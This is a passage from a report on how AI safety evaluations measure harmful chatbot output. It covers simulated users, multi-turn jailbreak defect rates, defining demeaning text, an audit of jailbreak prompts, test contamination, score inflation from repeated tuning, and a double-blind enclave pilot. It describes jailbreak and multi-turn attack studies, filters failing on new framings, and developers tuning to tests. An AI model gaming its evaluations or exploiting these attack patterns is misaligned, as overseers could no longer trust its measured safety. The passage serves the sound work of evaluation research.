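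Magooda and colleagues warned that a language model might not behave like a real user, and later studies have confirmed this. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 people to play customers of an airline or a shop in 165 tasks. They then had 31 language models play the same customers. The same automated customer-service agent succeeded in 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. As a customer, GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people, and it rarely wrote short messages. The people gave less information at a time and were more likely to complain.

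Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, found much the same when they compared simulated conversations with 1,000 real ones on 16 subjects. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation, while GPT-4o-mini, told only to act as a human user, wrote 418. Simulated users also tended to give more praise and reveal more about themselves.

Both studies looked at how helpful a system is, so they do not show how unrealistic simulated users affect a harm rate. A polite simulated customer may never send the angry message that draws a cruel reply, which would make the rate too low. But harm tests often tell the simulated user to be provocative, which may make the rate higher than ordinary customers would experience.

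Jindal and colleagues' results suggest that the choice of simulated user affects the defect rate. They gave their simulated users 32 personalities, made from high and low levels of five traits, such as extraversion and agreeableness. The average defect rate was 6.69%, but 13.33% when all five traits were high. Finding a language model to play the user was difficult because some candidates attacked too bluntly, repeated themselves or refused to attack.

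Magooda and colleagues also worried that a language model might not reproduce how some groups write, so that a test would underestimate the harm to them. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) studied this with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and found that simulated users were the poorest substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. The tasks were again about shopping, but the finding makes the worry more plausible.

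Better instructions may not solve the problem. When Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a description based on how people behaved, some of its behaviors became more human, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. People from different groups scored 92.7 when compared with one another. Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulated users for broad comparisons, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks to check whether the systems rank in the same order.

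### Fixed cases and cases that adapt

A developer can avoid simulated users by fixing every word in advance, as Chen and colleagues did. They finished all 11,167 cases before testing any model, saved the responses, and then had GLM-5.2 score them with the same settings throughout. This makes the test easy to repeat, but they had to leave out attacks that adapt to the target, because nobody can write the next step of such an attack until the target has responded.

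That omission is serious for anyone worried about determined attackers, because people in Nasr and colleagues' contest seemed to get their advantage from adapting to the defence. Chen and colleagues also had not checked their judge, which was one of the five models under test, against people. They warn against treating the results as a general safety certification.

Adding stock jailbreaks to a fixed set does not necessarily make up for the loss. *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026) compared plain harmful requests with the same kind of request in a conventional jailbreak template. The templates barely increased the share of unsafe responses from two Qwen models, including the one from which Thomson was built. MiniMax-M3 gave fewer unsafe responses with the templates than without them. A suite with many such variants may have a high pass rate partly because they are easy to resist.

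Jindal and colleagues sent each opening prompt on its own and also used it to start a conversation in which a simulated user adapted to the model's replies. The defect rate was 3.39% for the single prompts and 6.69% for the conversations. Mixtral 8x7B had a lower defect rate than GPT-4o on single prompts (2.02% against 3.69%) but a higher one in conversations (8.16% against 5.70%).

It would be wrong to conclude that adapting makes a model twice as likely to produce something harmful. The conversations lasted up to five, six or seven turns, and a single harmful response was enough to make the whole conversation a defect. If each response had an independent 3.39% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one in six turns would be:

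1 − (1 − 0.0339)⁶ ≈ 18.7%

The observed rate was well below that, probably because the simulated user began with innocent messages. To find out whether a model becomes less safe as a conversation goes on, researchers need the rate for each turn. *Beyond Binary Labels* calculated this and found a steady rise. But its conversations introduced the harmful intent gradually, so some of the rise may come from requests that became more openly harmful.

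A test can compromise between fixed and adaptive cases. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) keeps the attacker's initial goal, the roles, the model's settings and the scoring the same, and varies only the length of the conversation. The wording differs between runs, so the test is less repeatable than a fixed list of cases, but it can include attacks that unfold over many turns.

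## Defining a harm precisely enough to count it

An automated test applies one definition of harm to every case, so a gap in the definition affects every result. Many published tests do not state a definition. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed benchmarks for language models, which are published test sets that come with a scoring method. Of these, 348 explicitly defined what they were measuring and 99 did not. The reviewers considered the definition contested in 225 cases and widely agreed in 203. The benchmarks came from 445 articles at six major research venues, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety testing. The review covered benchmarks in general, and harms such as demeaning text are harder to define than most of what benchmarks measure.

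### From a broad idea to a number

Social scientists have measured democracy, ideology and media bias for decades, although nobody can observe these concepts directly and people disagree about what they are. Wallach and colleagues adapt a framework for measuring such concepts that the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier published in 2001. The framework has four levels, each linked to the next by a process. Wallach and colleagues illustrate it throughout with a test for text that demeans social groups.

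| Level | In the demeaning-text example | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | Everything people might mean by text that demeans a social group | Systematisation: choose the groups and describe what to look for |
| Systematised concept | An explicit definition, based on particular patterns of language about particular groups | Operationalisation: write guidelines, train annotators and set a rule for adding up |
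| Measurement instruments | The guidelines, the annotators or classifier, and the adding-up rule | Application: collect responses and label them |
| Measurements | A count for each response, and a total | Interrogation: check whether the counts are valid, and revise the earlier levels if not |

Keeping the definition separate from the instruments makes it easier to see what has gone wrong. Suppose a customer complains about a joke that the travel company's test scored as harmless. If the company's definition doesn't cover such jokes, retraining the annotators won't help, and the company has to decide whether to change the definition. If the definition covers the joke and the annotators missed it, clearer guidelines may be enough. Wallach and colleagues call an argument about the definition a conceptual debate and an argument about the instruments an operational one. They think machine-learning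 researchers often skip the conceptual debate by going straight from a broad idea to a data set.

Harms that sound purely factual also need a definition. To count how often a system copies its training data, evaluators must decide how long a matching passage has to be. With a minimum of 30 tokens (words or parts of words), they will count at least as many passages as with a minimum of 50, and probably more, so the same responses can produce two different rates. They must also decide whether a translation counts as a copy and whether to include passages that only a determined attacker could extract. These decisions can have legal and commercial consequences because the rates matter in disputes over copyright and privacy.

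### Counting text that demeans social groups

The first decision is which groups to include. Wallach and colleagues choose women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. Under this definition, text that demeans a religious group would score zero.

The researchers start from the definition given earlier, which includes dehumanising associations and threats to people's dignity. Two people could accept that definition and still disagree about whether a joke meets it, because it does not specify what to look for in the text. The researchers therefore draw on linguistics, social psychology and anthropology for patterns that people can identify in a text. These include equating a group with an animal, an object or a disease, calling for a group to be treated like animals, and describing a group as having the qualities of an object.

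Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, worked out a much fuller list. Representational harms arise when a system shows some social groups in a worse light than others, demeans them or ignores their existence. Speech act theory treats an utterance as something a speaker does. "Can you pass the salt?" is phrased as a question, but its purpose is to make a request, and its effect may be that someone passes the salt. Corvi and colleagues use the theory to separate what a system does, such as demeaning a group, from the effect on the world. The harm is the effect, which is to reinforce a social hierarchy that disadvantages that group. A test that examines only responses can count demeaning acts, but it cannot measure how they change readers' beliefs.

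They define demeaning text as text that takes power away from a group, or from someone as a member of it, by presenting the group as different from others. Their table lists 20 patterns under four headings: stigmatising a group, treating it as alien, reducing it to a single feature and dehumanising it. The patterns include slurs, but also praise such as "so brave in the face of so much adversity", which reduces people to one flattering trait. They say some groups may need further patterns.

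Each pattern becomes an indicator, a variable that records how many times the pattern occurs in a response. Suppose the travel chatbot writes that passengers over 75 are like lost luggage, heavy and battered. The comparison with luggage counts as one occurrence of equating a group with an object. "Heavy and battered" describes the group as having an object's qualities, which could count as one occurrence or two. The guidelines need a rule for such cases before anyone starts counting.

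The guidelines also depend on who will use them. Sociolinguists are trained to recognise patterns of language, while members of the groups may notice things that others miss. Crowdworkers usually cost least but may need more training. All of them need a definition of each pattern, with examples, counterexamples and an explanation of how it can appear in different contexts. The organisers then run pilot studies to find where annotators disagree or misunderstand. If annotators cannot apply 20 patterns reliably, or the work costs too much, the organisers may have to simplify the definition.

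Finally, Wallach and colleagues add up the indicators, first the counts for all the patterns within each response and then the totals across responses. This measures the total amount of demeaning text, whereas a harm rate measures the share of responses that contain any. One can rise while the other falls. Suppose one version of the chatbot produces 14 demeaning responses out of 200, each with a single pattern, and a new version produces four, each with five patterns. The harm rate falls from 7% to 2%, but the total rises from 14 to 20. A company that wants to know how many customers will meet demeaning text should use the rate. If it is more concerned about sustained abuse, it should also look at the total.

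Simple addition treats every pattern as equally serious. On Corvi and colleagues' list, calling a group "such babies" and threatening its members with violence can each score one point under the same heading. A company can give some patterns more weight, but it then has to justify the weights.

Someone must also decide which responses to count. To find out what a typical user is likely to see, Wallach and colleagues would take a random sample of responses from ordinary use. To help engineers build a filter, they might use responses to deliberate attacks. A system that has not yet been released has no ordinary users to sample. Replaying messages from another chatbot's users only partly solves this, because their later messages were replies to that chatbot's responses.

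### Seven kinds of evidence that a count is valid

Nobody has a set of correct labels for demeaning text, because people would first have to agree on what counts as demeaning. Wallach and colleagues therefore recommend gathering seven kinds of evidence about whether a measurement is valid. *EvalSafetyGap* also warns against treating validity as a single yes-or-no property, and one kind of evidence can support a count while another undermines it.

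Face validity is the extent to which the definition and the instruments look reasonable. A colleague who reads them might notice that the list of patterns omits common slurs, or that the rule for adding up annotators' judgments ignores differences in their expertise. Anyone can make this check, but it is subjective.

Content validity is the extent to which the definition covers the important parts of the idea and nothing else, and to which the instruments follow the definition. Checking the definition includes asking disabled people whether the patterns cover the ways in which text demeans them. They might say that the list should include calling disabled people "inspirational", or they might dispute the whole approach of looking for patterns. An audit of the instruments might find a software bug that leaves one pattern out of the total.

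A count has convergent validity if it agrees with other measurements of the same thing. For example, the annotators' counts should resemble those of a classifier trained to find the same patterns. If they don't, at least one of the instruments is faulty. If the classifier was trained to find stereotypes instead, a large difference would be harder to interpret, because the definitions would differ too. The comparison also requires a validated instrument, and these are scarce.

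Discriminant validity requires counts of demeaning text to differ enough from a measure of negative sentiment. A complaint about a dirty hotel is negative but demeans nobody, while praising a 70-year-old for bravely boarding a plane is positive but may still be demeaning. If the counts track negative sentiment very closely, they are probably measuring that instead. Finding no relation at all would also be suspicious, because demeaning text is often hostile.

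Hypothesis validity is the extent to which the counts agree with something already known about the harm. If demeaning text is a common source of user complaints, for example, the counts should be consistent with that. Predictive validity is the extent to which the counts predict something outside the definition that is related to the harm. Demeaning text about a group often comes in reply to prompts that mention the group, so the company can check whether a response's count predicts whether the prompt mentioned one of the chosen groups. A poor measure can easily pass this check. A program that flagged every response containing the word "pensioner" would predict the prompts very well, while counting hundreds of harmless hotel recommendations as demeaning.

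Finally, consequential validity concerns the effects of making and using the measurements. A filter based on the counts might block an 80-year-old customer who wants help writing about being treated like luggage. The measurements could also harm annotators, if the work is distressing or badly paid, or groups that the definition leaves out, because developers may give them less attention. Wallach and colleagues do not set a pass mark for any of the seven. They say only that the standard of evidence should be higher when more depends on the result.

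### An audit of 160 "harmful" prompts

A test can lack content validity even when its definition comes from a written policy. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 prompts for a large comparison of jailbreaks, with ten in each of 16 categories. The prompts were supposed to request things that major AI companies' usage policies forbid. Even without a jailbreak, the recorded success rates ranged from 31% to 52% across models, and reached 80% to 94% in some categories, including adult content.

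Chouldechova and colleagues suspected that the prompts were at fault, so they read them. One was a request for tips on using adult dating apps, and another was a question about how the subscription model of adult websites works. They concluded that a system could answer many of the 160 prompts without violating the policies under any reasonable reading.

They checked each of the ten prompts about political activities against the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time of the original study. The policy prohibited users from performing or facilitating political campaigning or lobbying, including producing campaign materials aimed at particular demographic groups. They judged that answering would clearly break the policy for one prompt, be borderline for seven and clearly not break it for two.

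The clear violation was a request for advice on targeting undecided voters with AI-generated messages, which Meta's Llama 3 refused. Many of the other prompts began with "Can you", so a model could take them as questions about its abilities. When one asked whether the model could provide persuasive scripts for phoning constituents, Llama 3 replied with a template so generic that the researchers doubted whether it was persuasive or aimed at anyone in particular.

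These gradings greatly affect the success rate. If a model refused the one clear violation and answered the other nine prompts, a judge that counted every answer as harmful would report a 90% success rate, even though the model had never clearly broken the policy. Chu and colleagues reported success rates above 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and presented them as striking given OpenAI's explicit ban. Chouldechova and colleagues call that conclusion misleading.

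Some of the researchers' gradings are open to argument. They graded a request for a large number of posts promoting "my political campaign" as one of the two clear non-violations, mainly because it gave no details and Llama 3 asked for some. They accept that a model might break the policy if it chose the issues itself and wrote the posts. The seven borderline cases also show that the policy needed systematising, because nobody can say whether a vague list of steps "facilitates" lobbying until someone decides how useful the help has to be. Because the researchers graded only the political prompts individually, their figures don't show how many of the other 150 prompts were unsuitable.

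### Why practitioners built their own tests

People who test products for a living have run into similar problems. Harvey, Sheng and colleagues interviewed 12 of them between June and August 2024 for *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* (2025). Half worked at large technology companies, and the rest at AI start-ups, other large companies and a non-profit. The interviewees knew of many public data sets and tools for measuring representational harms, but no more than two people used any particular one, and all 12 had rejected at least one.

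Participants often did not believe that a tool measured what it claimed to. One found that many samples in a data set for measuring gender bias in hate-speech detectors merely contained words about gender. Another said that every public benchmark the team used had a few rows that made no sense, which cast doubt on the rest. Participants also complained that harms were poorly defined, though they did not have this trouble with things anyone can observe directly, such as whether a system generates phone numbers.

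Even a sound data set could be wrong for the product. A list of racial stereotypes, for example, may have little to do with how a particular workplace assistant fails. Harvey and colleagues report that all 12 participants had rejected tools for being too general, although *Gaps Between Research and Practice When Measuring Representational Harms* (2024), an earlier report on the same interviews, gives the number as 11. Half were uncomfortable with public data sets because a model might have been trained on them. Others could not interpret the results. One said that once you get a number, you have to decide "when will this number become problematic?"

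Some obstacles had nothing to do with quality. Licences prevented companies from using certain data sets, and confidentiality agreements stopped them from sending customers' data to outside tools. Some participants had no time to search for a suitable test, and some gave low priority to measuring harms they did not know how to fix. In *Gaps Between Research and Practice When Measuring Representational Harms*, participants describe colleagues who thought outright demeaning content was too rare in current models to be worth measuring, a belief that is hard to check without measuring it.

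So the practitioners built their own tests. Many drew on their companies' private data, and one team wrote workplace scenarios because the public ones resembled casual chat. Others made their own version of a data set they were not allowed to use, or used a public benchmark as inspiration for an internal one. One participant's organisation preferred a small set of cases that every version had to pass, as in ordinary software testing, which the participant described as "the 30 cases that should not fail if we change anything". Such a set can catch regressions, but 30 hand-picked cases are little use for estimating how common a harm is.

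The interviews cannot show how widespread these problems are. The researchers emailed 73 strangers and got one interview, so they relied heavily on personal contacts and social media. People who had struggled with public tools may have been more willing to talk. Several of the researchers had faced the same difficulties in their own work, which influenced the questions they asked.

### Objections to the extra work

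Wallach and colleagues answer several objections they have heard in conversation, including that current tests are flawed but more or less work, and everyone uses them. They reply that this is no longer good enough for systems in wide use, and that a shared way of defining harms would make it easier to see which results can be compared. The 160 prompts support their first point, since a widely cited study drew a confident conclusion from questions that were mostly borderline. But their position paper argues from examples and does not report a trial in which tests built with the framework predicted real harm better than tests built without it.

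Other people say that they already think about their assumptions or check their instruments against labelled data. The researchers answer that people who have thought about their assumptions should find them easy to write down, and may discover some they hadn't noticed. Labelled data provides only one narrow kind of evidence, and the labels may themselves rest on a poor definition. If the people who labelled the travel company's data never considered that compliments could be demeaning, a judge could match their labels perfectly and still miss every patronising compliment.

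Some engineers object that testing AI is not social science, or that they have no time or money to consult social scientists. The researchers reply that people use these systems for subjective, human tasks, so measuring the systems' behaviour is a kind of social science. They add that engineers can use the framework without consulting an expert, but that consulting one is wise when a lot depends on the result. Expert advice is most useful when writing the definition and checking validity. This is a reasonable reply, but the work still takes time and money. The participants who had no time to look for an existing test would probably struggle to find time for interviews with community groups, pilot studies and an audit. The researchers admit that getting their field to adopt the framework will take a lot of work.

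### Whether a count can capture a contested harm

A more fundamental objection is that some harms lose their meaning when people reduce them to a count. Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*, argue this about pictures of people's cultures. They borrow the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's distinction between thin and thick descriptions. A thin description of a wink is that someone closed one eye. A thick description includes what the wink meant, such as a shared secret, a flirtation or a joke.

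The researchers worked with 37 people in India, Pakistan and Sri Lanka. Participants wrote prompts about their own cultures, commented individually on the resulting pictures and then discussed them in workshops of about four hours. The researchers deliberately did not define what counts as a good representation.

Some of the participants' judgements would be easy to count. Sri Lanka has only one Lotus Tower, so a picture of it is either right or wrong. Others depended on local knowledge. One Pakistani participant objected to a picture of women wearing jewellery at the Press Club, because women go there to protest and these looked as if they were on a picnic. Another objected that all the men had beards. Any one of those men might have been realistic, but together they suggested a stereotype. Some participants could say only that "there's a vibe" when asked what was wrong.

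Even when people are willing to give a score, it may not show such reasons. A Sri Lankan participant gave two out of five to a picture of a family celebration in which the mother looked European and a boy seemed to be wearing a sari, but a developer who saw only the score would not know what to fix.

The standard for a good picture also varied with place and time. A participant from Kashmir, where most people are Muslim, said that adding more women in hijabs did not make pictures of Kashmiri women more diverse. She also wanted to see non-Muslim women and Muslim women without hijabs. Another participant said that covering the head had once been part of Punjabi culture but no longer was. A single written rule for South Asia would have been wrong in some places and gone out of date in others.

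Wallach and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the fact that people disagree. They argue that an explicit definition lets outsiders challenge the measurement. Any measurement has to include some meanings of a harm and exclude others. If nobody writes those choices down, they stay hidden in data sets and software, where few people other than machine-learning specialists can find them. A person over 75 who could not easily object to a line of code could read a list of patterns and say that it omits being spoken to like a child.

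Microsoft has tried to involve outsiders in defining harms. *Measurement is the key to helping keep AI on track* (Ray, 2024), an article on the company's website, describes how Wallach's team worked on fairness towards disabled people. The team studied how a system's responses can reflect prejudice against them, talked to community leaders about their experiences with AI, and used the findings to define what it would measure. The article does not mention any case in which those leaders changed the definition, so it is better evidence that the team consulted them than that they influenced the result.

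The two groups of researchers disagree less than they first appear to. Qadri and colleagues want both thick and thin evaluation, and Wallach and colleagues say that measurement can include qualitative work. A workshop may be a good way to write a definition. When Pakistani participants argued about pictures of women in traditional clothes, one defended the pictures as true to the culture. Another replied that all the pictures showed the same culture, and suggested that one in four could show a woman from "a modern society". Someone could check that criterion by counting, but only across a set of pictures.

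They still differ over how much of people's knowledge can be written down as rules. If only local people can tell that a scene is wrong, a company can hire them as annotators, but part of the definition will remain unwritten. The workshops did not test whether participants, given time and examples, could have turned "a vibe" into guidelines that a stranger could follow. They could probably have written some of it down, since they explained the picnic and the beards clearly enough.

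A count of listed patterns can support the claim that a new version of the travel chatbot compares older people to objects less often than the old one did, but not that older people will feel respected. A private test like those the practitioners built may suit the product better than any public one. But the benefit that Wallach and colleagues expect also depends on companies showing their definitions to outsiders, because people can't contest a definition they haven't seen.

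### The definition in a manual test

This dispute also arises in manual testing. A person can read each response in context without consulting a list, but anyone who marks a response as harmful is applying some definition, even if only in their head. Suppose two testers carefully read the same ten jokes about older travellers. One objects to any joke about age and marks six as demeaning, while the other objects only to insults and marks two. More practice will not make their counts agree unless they discuss what they mean by "demeaning".

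Unstated definitions can also carry over into automated tests. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks for stereotyping, relied on crowdworkers and gave them only a broad definition of a stereotype. Wallach and colleagues point out that the workers had to use their own understanding, and may have disagreed about whether a true generalisation about a group can be a stereotype. Anyone who runs those benchmarks today is using a mixture of the workers' definitions.

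A person has an advantage over a fixed list because a tester can report a patronising compliment that matches no pattern, whereas an annotator who follows the guidelines strictly has to score it as zero. If the tester records what was wrong with the compliment instead of just writing "harmful", the company can add a pattern to its definition and count it in the next version, and the next tester won't have to work out the problem again.

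## Why test prompts are held out and how they are kept secret

The travel company now has a definition of demeaning text and 200 prompts for measuring it, and it has to decide who may see the prompts. Half of the practitioners Harvey and colleagues interviewed were uneasy about public data sets because a model might have trained on them. If developers know the prompts, the test can become misleading in two ways. The prompts may end up in the training data, so that the chatbot learns good answers to those prompts in particular. Or the developers may keep adjusting the chatbot until it does well on the test, even if it never trains on the prompts. Either way, the measured harm rate falls while customers see about as much demeaning text as before.

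### How test prompts get into training data

Contamination is the presence of test prompts, or close copies, in the data on which a system trained. It can happen without bad intent, because developers collect enormous amounts of text from the web, including published test sets. Testers also expose their prompts whenever they send them to a commercial model through its maker's ordinary service, which receives them as plain text. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, doubt that contracts and promises not to keep logs can rule out accidents. They cite Xu and colleagues, who found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in about half of 31 models, and Schaeffer and colleagues, who found that contamination inflates scores more when there is more of it and when the model is larger.

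Tests of harmful content leak into training data in the same way. *Baszta* (Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski, 2026) describes a classifier that flags hateful, sexual and other unsafe text in Polish. The team drew its 26,248 training examples largely from existing public collections, then checked whether they overlapped with the benchmarks it hoped to use for testing. Of the 900 items in the PL-Guard benchmark, 899 were already in the training data, because the team had added PL-Guard as an ordinary source of examples. The team left PL-Guard out of its results and reported the mistake as a warning to others.

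Few people can make such a check, because it requires access to the training data. Górski and colleagues had that access, but customers of large AI companies do not. Searching for exact matches, as they did for another benchmark, would also miss a prompt that someone had reworded or translated.

### Fixes that fit only the test

Developers usually test a model, fix the problems they find and test it again before deciding whether to release it. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, describes this cycle in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Developers learn a little more about the test in each round. Suppose three of the travel chatbot's 14 bad responses compare older passengers to luggage. An engineer adds an instruction never to do that, and the chatbot now passes on those three prompts. The harm rate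 drops from 7% to 5.5%, but the chatbot may still be just as likely to compare older people to worn-out furniture.

The rate can fall even if nothing improves at all. Suppose that each of the 200 prompts has a 7% chance of drawing a flagged response every time it runs. The team tries 20 rewordings of the chatbot's instructions, none of which makes any real difference. A run produces 14 flags on average, but chance moves the count up and down, and about 5.6% of runs produce eight or fewer. The probability that at least one run in 20 does so is much higher:

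1 − (1 − 0.056)²⁰ ≈ 68%

The team keeps the wording with the fewest flags and will typically report a harm rate of about 4%. On 200 new prompts of the same kind, the same wording would score about 7% again. This gap appears even though no prompt has leaked and nobody has done anything that looks like cheating. A larger test set narrows the gap but doesn't remove it. With 2,000 prompts, the best of 20 useless rewordings would still score about 6%. In practice some of the changes will help, so the score more often overstates a real improvement than shows one where none exists.

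In 2015 Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a partial remedy called the reusable holdout. Analysts work freely on one set of data and consult a held-out set only through a program. If the two sets give similar results, the program returns the result from the analysts' own set. If the results differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out result with some random noise added. The analysts learn so little about individual held-out cases that they can ask many more questions before the answers become unreliable.

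Few harm tests work this way, and choosing the best of many attempts is common. Trask and colleagues mention a developer that tried 27 private versions of its model on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, and published the best score. In a milder case, Górski and colleagues admit that they used Gadzi Język, another Polish benchmark, to choose their best model. None of the benchmark's 520 texts appeared in their training data, but they warn that choosing the model this way biases its score.

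They also show that a fix tuned to one test can fail elsewhere. This kind of classifier scores each text for each type of harm and flags the text if a score passes a threshold. The team first set the thresholds using part of Gadzi Język, where 97% of the texts involve crime and almost none are safe. The classifier then flagged every safe text as criminal, which would make it useless in a real product. After the team reset the thresholds with data that included safe text, the classifier became usable but caught less of the harmful material in the benchmark.

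### What contamination looks like in the results

A contaminated system should do much better on the public part of a test than on the private part. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2026) tested this by deliberately contaminating two systems. NOHARM measures how often medical advice from AI systems could harm a patient, including by leaving out something important. Its 1,100 tasks are 100 cases based on doctors' real requests for a specialist's opinion, plus ten variants of each. The researchers published 30% of the material and kept the rest private.

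For the first contaminated system, they pasted the public cases and the experts' recommendations into the instructions of Gemini 3.5 Flash, a Google model, and told it to use those recommendations wherever they applied. For the second, they trained MedGemma 1.5 4B, a small medical model, on 330 public examples. Both systems scored almost perfectly on the public cases but not on the private ones. None of the models in the main evaluation showed this pattern.

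This is good evidence that nobody had simply memorised the public cases. It is weaker evidence against milder contamination, because both deliberate examples were extreme. If a model that normally scores 60% had memorised a tenth of the public cases, its public score would rise by only four points, which could easily be mistaken for a chance difference between the two sets. Wu and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.95 between public and private scores. The models therefore ranked in nearly the same order on both parts, but the correlation would be just as high if every model had gained five points on the public cases.

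*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) reports a much larger gap. Young tested ten safety filters, classifiers that decide whether to block a prompt before it reaches a chatbot. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of 145 prompts written for the study, a drop of 57.2 percentage points. The smallest drop was 6.5 points, for IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B. Young suggests that the filters' training data may have included the public prompts, and that developers should judge a filter mainly by how well it performs on new ones.

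The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of contamination, because the new prompts also used different framings. Many presented a harmful request as academic research or corporate business, while the public ones included well-known jailbreaks from 2022 and 2023. A filter might fail on the new framings because they are harder, even if it had never been trained on the public prompts.

The mix of prompts also differed. A filter should block 135 of the 145 new prompts, whereas the public prompts included hundreds of harmless ones. (Young gives the number of public prompts as 1,300, but the sources listed in the study add up to 1,400.) A filter that lets most prompts through will score higher on a set with many harmless ones. But this accounts for at most about six points of Qwen3Guard's 57-point drop. Even if the filter had classified every harmless public prompt correctly, it must have caught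 about 84% of the harmful ones to score 91.0% overall. Catching 84% of the harmful prompts in the new set would have given it a score of about 85% there. The study cannot separate the effects of contamination and difficulty in the rest of the drop.

A cleaner design would be to write all the prompts in the same way, split them at random and publish one half. If a filter then did much better on the published half, a difference in difficulty would be unlikely to explain the gap.

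### Google's separate group of testers

A company can keep some of its test data from its own developers. Google's *Evaluate model and system for safety*, a guidance page last updated in November 2024, distinguishes development evaluations from assurance evaluations. Developers run development evaluations throughout training to see how close a model is to meeting the launch criteria and whether a fix has worked. They use prompts designed to make the model break a particular policy, or public academic benchmarks.

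At Google, a group outside the development team runs assurance evaluations to inform governance decisions, usually at the end of a training run or another milestone. Google strictly manages the data sets for these evaluations and passes only "high-level insights" back to the people training the model. The evaluations cover the company's safety policies and dangerous capabilities, such as helping with biological weapons.

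The limited feedback guards against the problem of the 20 rewordings. If the travel company had a separate testing group, it might tell the engineers that the chatbot does badly with jokes about older travellers, but not share the 14 prompts that drew bad responses. The engineers would then have to write their own prompts to find the cause, and would be more likely to fix the general problem. They would also work more slowly, since they could not see exactly what went wrong.

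Google's guidance adds that test data should stay out of the training data for classifiers as well as for the model. If the travel company trained a filter on its 200 test prompts, the filter would block those prompts and the measured harm rate would fall sharply, even though the chatbot had not changed.

The arrangement still depends on the company's discipline, because both groups work for it and outsiders cannot see how much information they share. The guidance also does not compare development and assurance results. Such a comparison would show how much the developers' own tests make a model look better than it is.

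### AILuminate's public and hidden prompts

An outside organisation can hold the prompts instead. MLCommons, a consortium that develops benchmarks, runs AILuminate, which covers 12 categories of hazard and includes a safety test and a separate test for jailbreaks. The safety test is available in English, French and Chinese. Each language has more than 24,000 prompts, of which 12,000 are public practice prompts and 12,000 are private prompts for the official test. MLCommons describes this split for versions 1.0 and 1.1, while Trask and colleagues refer to version 1.4 of the hazard definitions.

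According to MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard*, MLCommons' suppliers wrote more than twice as many prompts as the test needed, and MLCommons then divided them into a practice set and an official set. This is close to the cleaner design that Young's study lacked. If the division was random, a system that does much better on the practice prompts than on the official ones is probably overfitted to the practice prompts.

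Developers can use the AILuminate test at several levels of secrecy. MLCommons' *Technical Users* lists a demonstration with 1,200 prompts and two practice tests with 12,000 each. One practice test uses a judge that anyone can download, and the other uses AILuminate's private judge. The official test uses both the secret prompts and the private judge. Developers may use practice results internally, but only official results may appear under the MLCommons name.

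Keeping the judge private makes sense for the same reason as keeping the prompts private. A developer with unlimited access to a judge could train a model to produce whatever wording the judge accepts, without making the responses any safer. The online practice test shows developers the private judge's results, so they can still learn something about what it accepts.

Averaging the scores on public and private examples can hide the effect of memorisation. For a group of factual accuracy tests, Google DeepMind (2025) published 3,513 examples, kept another set private, and uses the average accuracy on the two sets as its main score. If a system had memorised enough public examples to raise its public score by ten points, the average would rise by five, and nobody who saw only the average could tell why. Wu and colleagues report the public and private scores separately, so readers can see any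 gap between them.

### The double-blind pilot of August 2026

A hidden test set can leak when someone runs it. Testers can avoid this if anyone can download the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), because they can then run everything on their own computers. But the maker of a commercial model will rarely hand over its weights, because they are valuable and others could misuse them. Testers then have to send their prompts to the company they want to hide them from.

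In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a trial of a way round this problem. The company says that it could not see the testers' prompts and that the testers could not see its model's weights (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). It carried out the trial with AVERI, MLCommons, the Singapore AI Safety Institute and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software.

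The method relies on a secure enclave, a protected area in a computer's processor. The enclave encrypts everything it holds in memory, so that even the company running the computer should be unable to read it. It can also produce a signed fingerprint of the software it is running, which lets an outsider check what will happen to data before sending any. Trask and colleagues describe seven steps:

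1. The model's owner gathers the weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator gathers the test prompts and any code for analysing the responses.
2. One of them rents a computer with an enclave. This party can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers.
3. Each party asks the enclave for the signed fingerprint and checks that it matches the software they agreed on.
4. If their programs have to fit together closely, each can supply a dummy version of its model or test for the other to practise with.
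5. Each party uploads its real material in encrypted form, and may black out secret parts of its code.
6. Each party reads the rest of the other's code. A program checks that the blacked-out parts use only approved functions, which cannot send data out of the enclave. Both parties then approve the run.
7. The enclave runs the test and releases the result to one or both of them, as they agreed beforehand.

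AVERI used this method to test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with AILuminate prompts that no model had ever processed, on subjects such as hate speech, self-harm, cyberattacks and chemical weapons. AVERI decrypted the responses, and its staff scored them manually. The Singapore institute then tested the same model with its own private prompts about harmful content in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the responses. An earlier trial in 2024, between Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, used only public material, consisting of OpenAI's old GPT-2 model and five rows of a data set.

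The pilot shows that two organisations can agree to work this way with assets they want to protect. It doesn't show how safe the model is, because Trask and colleagues report no harm rate. It also doesn't show whether hidden prompts give different results from known ones.

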